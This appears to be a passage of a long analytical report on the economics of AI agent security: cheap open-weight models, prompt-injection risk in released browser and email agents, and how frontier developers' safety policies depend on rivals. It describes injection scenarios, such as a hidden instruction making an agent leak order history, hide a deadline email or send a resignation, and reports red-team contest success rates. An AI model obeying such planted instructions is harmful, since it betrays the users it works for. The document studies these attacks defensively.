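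Missing safeguards matter to the buyer mainly if strangers can use the product. A shop has a problem if its public chatbot explains how to write malicious software, but an accountancy firm that uses the same model to sort invoices probably doesn't. The firm wouldn't protect anyone by refusing to use the model, since a criminal can download it anyway. The damage comes from the decision to publish the weights without adequate safeguards, and most buyers have little influence over that. If they rent the model from an American host, much of their money may never reach the developer.

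### A worked purchase

Suppose a company gives its agents 500,000 tasks a year like the ones Artificial Analysis uses. Switching from Fable to Kimi K3 would save $1.80 a task, or $0.9 million a year. Suppose also that a serious hijacking would do $15 million of damage, $5 million to the company and $10 million to customers and strangers. These damage figures are invented.

The switch pays off for the company as long as it raises the yearly risk of an incident by less than 18 percentage points ($0.9 million divided by the company's loss of $5 million per incident). If everyone's losses are counted, the total is $15 million per incident and the limit falls to 6 points.

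| Rise in yearly risk | Effect on the company | Effect on other people | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | +$0.7 million | −$0.4 million | +$0.3 million |
| 10 points | +$0.4 million | −$1.0 million | −$0.6 million |
| 20 points | −$0.1 million | −$2.0 million | −$2.1 million |

Between 6 and 18 points, the company gains by switching and society loses.

In practice, the company won't know how much the switch raises its risk, and published tests don't measure this. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as the US models to follow an attacker's instructions. Even if we assume that this makes an incident 12 times as likely, the increase depends on the company's yearly risk with a US model. If that risk is 0.5%, switching to a model as weak as R1-0528 adds 5.5 percentage points, and both the company and society gain. If it is 1%, the switch adds 11 points, and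 only the company gains. If it is 2%, the switch adds 22 points, and neither gains. Hardly any company could say which of these risks is its own.

Some of the $0.9 million may not be a saving to society. If $0.3 million of it was profit for the developer of the expensive model, the switch only moves that money from the developer to the buyer. Society then saves $0.6 million, and its limit falls from 6 points to 4.

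Competition can raise the company's own limit. If a rival has already switched and cut its prices, staying with the expensive model might cost the company another $0.3 million a year in lost profit. It would then switch as long as the rise was below 24 points. Society's limit stays the same, assuming the rival serves the lost customers just as well. So one deployer's choice of a weaker model can push others towards the same choice. It is harder to tell whether this has happened, because Crivello's acquaintances may be copying one another or may each be reacting to large bills from Anthropic.

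A company can also buy the cheap model and add a filter. Suppose the cheap model would raise the risk by 10 points, and a filter costing $100,000 a year would halve that rise. The filter cuts the company's expected loss by $250,000, so buying it is in the company's own interest. With the filter, switching to the cheap model leaves the company $550,000 better off and society as a whole $50,000 better off. If the filter cost $300,000 a year, however, the company would not buy it, even though it would still prevent $750,000 of expected losses overall.

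### Who gives the warnings

Many of the people who warn against cheap Chinese models would gain if companies stopped buying them. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's duties include advancing American leadership in AI, and its hijacking benchmark is private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. (A private benchmark does have the advantage that developers can't train on it.)

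CAISI has nevertheless published results that an agency trying only to frighten buyers would have had little reason to include. It found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than its closest American equivalent, and it reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack.

Anthropic's interest is more direct, since it lost Lindy's business to a Chinese model. Fasano and colleagues chose the attacks for their test of GLM-5.3 and found that none worked on Claude models with safeguards, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The general finding is more believable, because CAISI and the UK institute had already seen GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 attempt hacking tasks that their safeguards should have blocked. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned that open-weight models with such skills would speed up attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that he said this only weeks after OpenAI's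 own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated. In the UK and US test, K3 did not run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average.

Z.ai seems concerned about the danger. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the hacking risk, added safeguards and said it would keep the most sensitive features for approved security partners. This is some evidence against a simple race to the bottom among developers of cheap models, although such restrictions are hard to maintain once anyone can download the model.

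The people who recommend cheap models also have interests. Crivello saves millions by using them. The head of the hosting company Featherless, who told NPR that most users need a Honda rather than a Ferrari, sells access to cheap models. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed an open letter supporting open models in July 2026, and Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them. A finding is more reliable when several parties with different interests have reached it. By that measure, the weak safeguards of the leading Chinese models are well established, while their resistance to hijacking varies by model and is less certain.

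### When a cheap model is good enough

The argument for the cheap model is strong for much of what companies do with AI. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina who uses DeepSeek to find business leads, said that more than 90% of people don't need Anthropic's best models (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Meet the American techies*). If his model makes a mistake or obeys a hostile web page, he may get a useless list of companies. In the worked example, if the worst possible incident cost everyone combined only $100,000, switching to the cheap model would be worthwhile even if that incident happened every year.

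A company can also use cheap models for only part of its work. SmartBear, a software company, is testing whether it can send some of its prompts to open-weight models, and the head of Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, said it might one day do the same with simple tasks. This could achieve much of the saving while keeping the stronger model for dangerous work. But companies tend to sort tasks by difficulty, and a simple task is not necessarily safe. Sorting email is easier than proving a theorem, but it exposes the model to text from far more people, since anyone who knows the address can send a message. For security, a company should sort tasks by whose text the model reads and what it can do afterwards.

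Some companies may not know which model they are running, in which case they can't weigh the savings from a cheap model against the risk. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators worry businesses are unwittingly taking on risk by using open-source software that relies on Chinese AI.

Even well-informed buyers adopt new models before testers have assessed them. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had been using GLM-5.2 to manage his calendar, documents and email. CAISI's hijacking test covers the same three routes, and GLM-5.2 had resisted every public attack through them. Within days of Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, he switched to it for many of his daily tasks because it seemed "snappier". The British and American institutes published their assessment of K3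 a week after the launch, without a hijacking test.

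## How organisations come to release AI products with flaws they know about

A company that buys a cheap model may not know how easily attackers can hijack it, but a company that releases an AI agent often does, because its own testers have reported the problem. It may release the agent anyway, and this can happen without anyone deciding to lower the security standard.

### From exception to habit

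Suppose a software company is two weeks from launching an agent that answers customers' email. A tester finds that a hidden instruction in an incoming message can make the agent send a customer's order history to a stranger. The attack works 3 times in 100. The company's rules forbid releasing a product with a known serious flaw. The only thorough fix is a more restrictive design that would make the agent slower and less useful, so the head of product asks for an exception.

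An exception is a short document that describes the flaw, lists temporary protections, names the manager who accepts the risk and gives the team a deadline, say 90 days, to fix the flaw or ask again. The manager signs it and the agent goes on sale. Ninety days later nobody has complained, so the renewal takes five minutes. The team building the company's next agent asks for the same exception and cites the first as a precedent. After a year, the rule against known serious flaws is still in force, but testers no longer report this one because everyone knows about it, and the manual lists it under "known limitations".

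In a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* summarises her account. Engineers knew that the O-rings, rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, had a flaw. After each flight they worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, for example by adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C), and all seven crew members died.

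Vaughan found from the records that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it, although she had expected to find "amoral, calculating managers" who broke the rules. In a passage from her book quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she writes that engineers and managers came to define the situation in a way that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". NASA was a government agency trying to keep its shuttles flying, so normalisation doesn't require commercial rivals, but rivals can speed it up by making every delay more expensive.

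Luu's *Normalization of deviance* applied the idea to software companies, whose staff can come to see practices that horrify outsiders as normal. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied it to AI in a 2025 essay. He argues that companies let unreliable model output trigger important actions and gradually stop checking because it usually goes well. They "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

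In the example, 90 days without a known incident is little evidence that the agent is secure. If attackers try the trick ten times and each attempt has a 3% chance of working, there is a 74% chance that all ten fail. If they try a hundred times, the chance that all fail drops to 5%. The company doesn't know how many attempts there have been, so it can't distinguish a secure agent from one that nobody has attacked. It may also miss a successful attack, whereas NASA's engineers could at least look for damage after each flight.

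### Who gets the credit and who gets the blame

Inside a company, too, the person who accepts a risk may not be the one who suffers from it. A head of product, for example, gets credit for a launch immediately, and perhaps a bonus. If a serious incident has a 10% chance of happening each year and she changes jobs after two years, there is an 81% chance that no serious incident happens while she is there.

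The head of security is in a worse position. If he blocks the launch, the company can estimate the lost sales but can't see the attacks he prevented. If he allows it and a breach follows, people will ask why he didn't stop it. An exception suits them both, because it lets her launch the product and puts his objection on record.

The manager who signs off on a release may also hear a softened version of the problem. In Trend Micro's *90% of IT Decision Makers Believe Organizations Compromise on Cybersecurity* (2021), a survey about IT in general, 82% of IT decision-makers said they had felt pressed to play down the severity of security risks to their board. Trend Micro's UK technical director said they censored themselves for fear of seeming repetitive or too negative. The survey also found that IT leaders were nearly twice as likely as business leaders to say that managing the risk was the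 job of IT staff and the chief security officer. An organisation could accept a great deal of risk if its board leaves security to an IT department that plays down its warnings.

Sellers can also pass responsibility to their customers. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the help page for an agent that works inside the user's web browser, tells users that they "remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude", which include purchases and messages. Some of this is reasonable, because customers know best which of their accounts are sensitive. But users can't see instructions written in invisible text, or judge whether the agent will obey them.

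### Attacks that leave no trace

The red-teaming contest that CAISI described, in which participants hijacked all 13 frontier models at least once, partly tested whether users would notice an attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In nearly all of the 41 scenarios, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful, and in most of them the agent's final answer also had to give no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email. A hidden instruction in a marketing message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees nothing wrong and misses the deadline.

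The 464 participants, competing for $40,000 in prizes, succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, an attacker would need 8 attempts for an even chance of hijacking the weakest model and 139 for the strongest. Even 139 emails cost almost nothing to send. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants were not running out of ideas.

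These rates overstate the danger from an ordinary attacker. Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to find this out or guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. But participants couldn't adapt their attack to the agent's reply, while a patient attacker might do so over several days.

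Developers knew about the flaw before they released the agents discussed below. Gray Swan, the company that hosted the contest, had run an earlier one, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* described in July 2025. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the later paper, and each developer received the attacks that had worked on its own models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026, and a larger contest targeting agents in the form companies sell them was under way.

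Developers can train a model to resist the attacks found in a contest. However, Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that they can block particular techniques but not the whole class. In a more recent benchmark, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, attacks succeeded against frontier models from every provider. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has an interest in finding such attacks, though others have found them too.

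### What sellers said when they released their agents

OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. The company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote within days that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had trained the agent to ignore hostile instructions and set up systems to detect attacks. Users could also choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent can't use their accounts. On sensitive sites, a "watch mode" was supposed to pause the agent if the user looked at something else. Willison (2025) reports in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that watch mode didn't start when he tried it on GitHub and a bank's website. He welcomed Stuckey's candour but objected that OpenAI was leaving security decisions to users, which he called an unfair burden on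 almost anyone.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) compares prompt injection to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained a model to attack the Atlas agent, letting it try each attack in a simulator and learn from the result. In one test, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a hostile email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks and released the update to all users. It also advised users to avoid broad requests, such as asking the agent to review their email and do whatever is needed, although many people would want an agent for that kind of task.

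Microsoft was more cautious. When it announced Copilot Actions, an agent that works with files and apps on a Windows computer, it warned in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) that hidden content could lead the agent to leak data or install malicious software. It first released the feature as a preview for volunteer testers, switched it off by default, gave the agent its own account and a contained workspace, and promised further controls before general release. Some of these controls arrived within weeks. At first, switching the feature on gave agents access to six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a December update made Windows ask for consent first and let users set the permission for each agent. But the warning became milder. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*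 quotes an earlier version telling people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". The later version recommends that they read the information and understand the implications.

Google called prompt injection the main new threat to every browser with an agent, and an open challenge. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that checks each action the agent proposes. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so a hostile page can't influence it directly. Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task and asks the user before making a purchase. The full design keeps separate lists of the sites an agent may read and the sites where it may also click and type. Google first released a simpler version with only the second list, saying it was hard to get the balance right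 before seeing how people used the agent.

Unlike NASA, which persuaded itself that nothing was wrong, all three companies acknowledged the flaw publicly. They have judged that a useful agent with a known flaw is worth releasing if they limit the damage and keep improving it. They also have a reasonable argument for releasing early to a few people, since laboratory tests can't reproduce everything that users and attackers will do. Their decision to release is harder to defend when the agent reaches people who never read the warnings.

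### Whether the standard slipped

Anthropic's browser agent is the best case for checking for normalisation, because the company published figures at each stage. In August 2025, *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 users. Across 123 test cases, attacks had succeeded 23.6% of the time, and new protections reduced this to 11.2%. Anthropic wanted the figure "much closer to zero" before a wider release. Willison called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate and doubted that such agents were a good idea without complete protection.

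In November 2025 Anthropic opened the agent to all subscribers to Max, one of its more expensive plans. It had switched to a test in which an automated attacker gets 100 attempts in each simulated environment. In this test, 10.7% of attacks succeeded against the original version and 1.4% against the new one, which used Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk". By November 2026 the agent was available on every paid plan, and the help page listed an attack success rate below 0.08% for a later model, also based on Anthropic's own tests.

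This looks different from the exception in the example, which the company renewed because nothing had happened. Anthropic set a condition in advance, and its figures improved a great deal before it gave more people access. But it never said how close to zero the figures had to be, and it ran the tests itself, using techniques already known to work. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days, with Claude for Chrome among the targets.

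Anthropic also loosened some restrictions. During the trial, it blocked financial websites, and users had to opt in to an experimental mode to let the agent take most actions without asking. By late 2026, the agent could open financial sites with the user's permission. In the version most plans use, automatic approval was the default, with classifiers screening each action and stopping those that looked unsafe. The lower attack rate may well justify these changes. On its help page, Anthropic still strongly advises against using the agent to manage financial accounts or to access work accounts with sensitive company data, even though it sells the agent to companies. Administrators can limit the agent to approved sites, but companies that don't do this rely on their staff to follow the advice.

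A safer agent can still do more damage in total if many more people use it. The success rate of attacks fell 140-fold, from 11.2% to 0.08%, though the tests differ and the comparison is rough. If attackers make the same number of attempts per user, 140,000 users of the newer agent would suffer as many successful attacks as the 1,000 testers of the old one, and a larger number of users would suffer more. Security for each user has improved considerably, but whether it has kept up with the danger depends on how many people use the agent and what they let it do.

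There is only slight evidence that rivalry drove these releases. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all announced agents or new details about them between August and December 2025. This timing is consistent with a race, but it would also be expected if the technology became good enough for all four at about the same time. The clearest reference to competitors is in Anthropic's August announcement, which said that browser agents were "already emerging" and that this made its safety work especially urgent. That statement doesn't show that Anthropic would have waited longer if it had had no competitors.

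The lack of major incidents makes exceptions easy to renew, but it may not last. In December 2025 Willison wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection while no famous case had caused real economic harm. In August 2026 Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for it. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes how thieves used one of the cryptocurrency exchange's internal AI tools to help steal $6.3 billion. Nothing published so far establishes that they used prompt injection. But the case may get more attention from managers than a benchmark would, since 62% of respondents to Trend Micro's 2021 survey thought executives would take notice only after a breach of their own organisation.

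### What companies say about their own decisions

Most companies that use AI don't publish test results or exceptions, so the evidence about them comes from surveys. In March 2026, Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* reported that two-thirds of decision-makers had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. Two other surveys from early 2026 seem more encouraging. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* found that far more organisations were checking AI tools than before. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* summarises a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that concerns about risk were holding back the use of AI agents.

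| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro, 2021 | 5,321 IT and business decision-makers | 90% of those in IT said their business would compromise on security for other goals |
| Trend Micro, 2026 | 3,700 IT and business decision-makers | 67% had felt pressed to approve AI despite security concerns |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Organisations in its yearly survey | 64% assessed the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier |
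| Ponemon, 2026 | 1,878 IT and security practitioners | 38% had fully or partly adopted agents; 43% cited a lack of security controls as a reason not to |

Trend Micro's TrendAI business, which sells AI security, commissioned the 2026 survey, and Sapio Research carried it out (*Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise*, 2026). Sapio also ran the 2021 survey, which found similar pressure before most companies had any generative AI to approve. The questions differ, so the two surveys can't show whether the pressure has grown or eased, but they suggest that much of it is older than the AI boom.

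The kind of flaw that people are approving is probably new. A company that ships ordinary software with a known bug can usually expect to fix it, which ends the exception. Prompt injection has no complete fix, and OpenAI doubts there will ever be one, so an exception for it could last indefinitely. The flaw also matters more in an agent that can send email or move money than in a chatbot that only answers questions.

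The 2026 survey provides a little evidence about competition. One in seven respondents described their concerns as "extreme" but said the company had overridden them to keep pace with "competitors and internal demand". It is unclear whether this means a seventh of all respondents (about 14%) or a seventh of those who had felt pressed (about 10% of all respondents). The wording also combines competition with internal demand, which may have nothing to do with rivals. A sales director's request for a new tool is evidence of competitive pressure if a rival already has the tool and that is why the director wants it, but not if the director only wants to spend less time writing reports.

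The World Economic Forum and Trend Micro findings are compatible. If they had surveyed the same companies, at least 31% would have had both a process for checking AI tools and a respondent who had felt pressed to approve a tool. Having a process may even make such pressure more common, because at companies without one, staff simply start using AI tools and nobody has to approve them. The World Economic Forum's figure also includes different levels of care. Of all organisations, 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% assessed them only once, which is of limited use for a product whose model and permissions keep changing. About a third had no process.

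A company that refuses to let an AI agent read its email might still hastily approve an AI writing assistant under pressure. Ponemon's respondents also cited complicated integration (38%), high costs (32%) and unclear business value (28%) as reasons for holding back, so the 62% without agents were not all waiting for better security. But the survey is evidence that competition doesn't force every company to adopt whatever its rivals have.

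None of this shows what happened after people felt pressed. Some may have refused, or approved the tool with better protections. Others may have had exaggerated concerns, in which case overruling them was right. A survey also can't establish that an assessment was thorough, or that anyone acted on a bad result. Answers also differ by seniority. When Ponemon asked whether the organisation had tools or processes for responding to data leaks and prompt injection, 65% of top executives said yes, compared with 35% of ordinary staff. The executives may know about plans that staff haven't seen, or they may believe in protections that don't work in practice. A company's own list of exceptions would be better evidence, because it would show how many were renewed and how many ended with the flaw fixed.

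## How frontier developers tied their security promises to what rivals do

Companies seldom disclose the exceptions they grant themselves. But frontier developers publish their promises about future models, so anyone can see when a company weakened a promise and what reason it gave. Anthropic published the first such set of promises, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

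### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic built the policy from if-then commitments. If a model had certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards against misuse and stricter protection of the weights. It called each set of measures an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It set detailed requirements for ASL-2 and ASL-3 but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it understood later models better.

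An ASL covers misuse as well as theft, so the numbers are not equivalent to RAND's. But for weight security, the fourth level meant roughly the same in both schemes, according to Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. RAND's fourth level, SL4, is meant to protect against leading state-sponsored hackers.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic would have to stop if stricter measures weren't ready in time, and most readers took this as a promise to pause.

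The threat of a delay was meant to motivate Anthropic's own staff, and it seems to have worked. In a post about the third version, Anthropic (2026) says that it developed its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons because it needed to meet ASL-3, and that it switched on the ASL-3 measures in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but the classifiers exist, and outsiders have spent thousands of hours attacking them. The episode suggests that a promise with a penalty attached can raise security even at a company racing its rivals.

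### The exception for rivals

Anthropic's 2023 policy already had a very narrow exception. The company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it.

The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, allowed the company to lower its protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protections. Anthropic also had to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act, but the exception no longer required an emergency or a bad actor. It appeared in a footnote. Williams and Freund point out that the exception made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle, yet many people went on believing that the promise to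 pause was firm, and Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic also loosened some commitments for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 it extended the time between its main rounds of testing from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and it had just missed a deadline by three days. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak makes possible more easily than theft does, and that few employees could steal a model.

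That may be right, but a company that narrows a standard just as it takes effect gives people reason to suspect that it couldn't meet the original. Whatever the motive, neither change is evidence of a race.

### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. The second group includes, as recommendations, SL4 security for model weights and a "strong argument" that a very capable model won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also removed the language that implied a pause.

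Anthropic also removed a threshold that it was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this line, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 of the policy, released two weeks later, dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had decided that the old policy did not require one.

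The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to strengthen its protections while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

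An invented example shows when this reasoning holds for weight security. Suppose Anthropic and a rival have equally dangerous models, and a hostile state tries to steal both. It has a 50% chance of succeeding against Anthropic and an 80% chance against the rival, so its chance of getting at least one model is 90%. If Anthropic spends heavily and cuts the state's chance against it to 10%, the state still has an 82% chance of getting a model. If the rival also cuts its figure to 10%, that chance drops to 19%. Anthropic's work alone lowers the risk by 8 percentage points, but would lower it by 40 if the rival had no comparable model. The argument for waiting on others is therefore good only when several companies are at a similar level.

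Anthropic had three further reasons. First, it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use those tests to show that the risk was low, nor could it use them to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the strongest protections seemed out of reach for one company. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

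The RAND quotation doesn't support the change very well. It is about SL5, whereas the standard Anthropic moved was SL4, which is difficult and expensive but which RAND did not call impossible. RAND's judgement also dates from 2024, before Thiergart and colleagues drafted their plan for reaching SL5. The quotation does justify refusing to promise SL5, and Anthropic offers it only to illustrate how hard the higher levels are.

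Anthropic could also have set easy requirements for the levels it had left blank. This would have lowered the standard in a way that outsiders would have found much harder to notice. Anthropic says it rejected this option because it would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They worry most about the loss of the promise to pause, because without it Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny for breaking that promise, but will probably face much less if it reports that the risk is too high and defends the release anyway. They were less troubled than some other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

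They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. It promised to keep its ASL-3 measures whatever competitors do. It did weaken its commitment to stronger measures later, but the higher ASL standards had never been clearly defined.

In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They prefer dropping the promise because they think a company should be honest about a commitment it won't follow. The argument is partly persuasive, but it assumes that Anthropic would not have paused. If there was even a modest chance that it would, dropping the promise gave something up.

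In return, Anthropic promised to publish two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff can use. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public but non-binding goals. Williams and Freund value both but note that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest commitments it could have made with little sacrifice, such as a minimum level of spending on the Roadmap's goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models.

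Anthropic also makes a new promise. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a significantly better protection, and it could do the same at comparable or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it. This is the reverse of the old footnote, and Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy it. The promise is mild, though, because Anthropic says it won't necessarily delay a model to keep it. The cost condition also excludes more expensive protections, which are the ones a company is most tempted not to match.

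### Which way the conditions point

The old exception and the new commitments both tie Anthropic's security to that of other companies. Before 2026, Anthropic started with a high standard and could lower it if rivals didn't meet it. Now it starts with a lower standard and will raise it if rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

Companies can't see each other's security perfectly, so much depends on what their policies require when they lack evidence about rivals. Two companies that start with high security and lower it only for good reason can stay there indefinitely. If they start with low security and raise it only for good reason, they can get stuck, even though each would gladly match the other at a higher level. This is the stag hunt again, and the written policies determine which outcome is the default.

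The evidence Anthropic requires will be hard to get. If it develops a model above the highest threshold, it promises to match its competitors' protections when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model can show that the risk is contained. One secretive company can therefore keep the promise from taking effect. Even if there were five such competitors, all of them careful, and Anthropic had an 80% chance of getting good evidence about each, it would have evidence about all five only about a third of the time.

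Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgement. Its other major promise is to delay development and release if it is clearly ahead and no competitor is about to develop a similar model. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. This fits the theft example, in which the leader's own security makes the most difference.

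### Later versions and a first test

None of the four later versions brought back the pause or made SL4 a commitment. In version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

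Version 3.4, of July 2026, made some commitments stricter and others looser. Anthropic must now disclose when it has redacted part of a public Risk Report. But it need only show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously everyone with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic also specified that it would not consider its threshold for automated research crossed if AI was greatly speeding up its work but overall progress was steady or slowing. It still listed 3.4 as the current version on December 2, 2026.

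The Roadmap has produced some results. By April, Anthropic had launched the research projects it had promised on unusually strong security. In October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met its goal of building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward scheme combined. So a company can pursue a goal that isn't binding, although launching a project is much easier than reaching SL4.

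The move of SL4 began to matter in practice in November 2026. On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before, Anthropic had written that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

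Anthropic gave METR, an outside testing organisation, extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect model weights at roughly SL4. Its own plan is to research stronger security, keep complete logs of its AI development, improve its red-teaming and publish reports. Version 3.0 created this gap between its recommendations and its plan. Companies don't publish their security level, so Anthropic may be close to SL4, but it has not promised to reach it.

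### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

By the spring of 2025, the other two leading American developers had also said publicly that their protections might depend on their rivals'. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements if another company releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

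Google DeepMind tied its security measures to those of its rivals more loosely in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework recommends certain measures to the whole industry, on the grounds that they do society little good unless all relevant developers adopt them. Google DeepMind's own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

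| Framework | When rivals' conduct matters | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections | May lower its protections while pressing the US government to act |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Rivals with similar models are demonstrably careful, or Anthropic is clearly ahead | Must match them, or contain the risk before going on |
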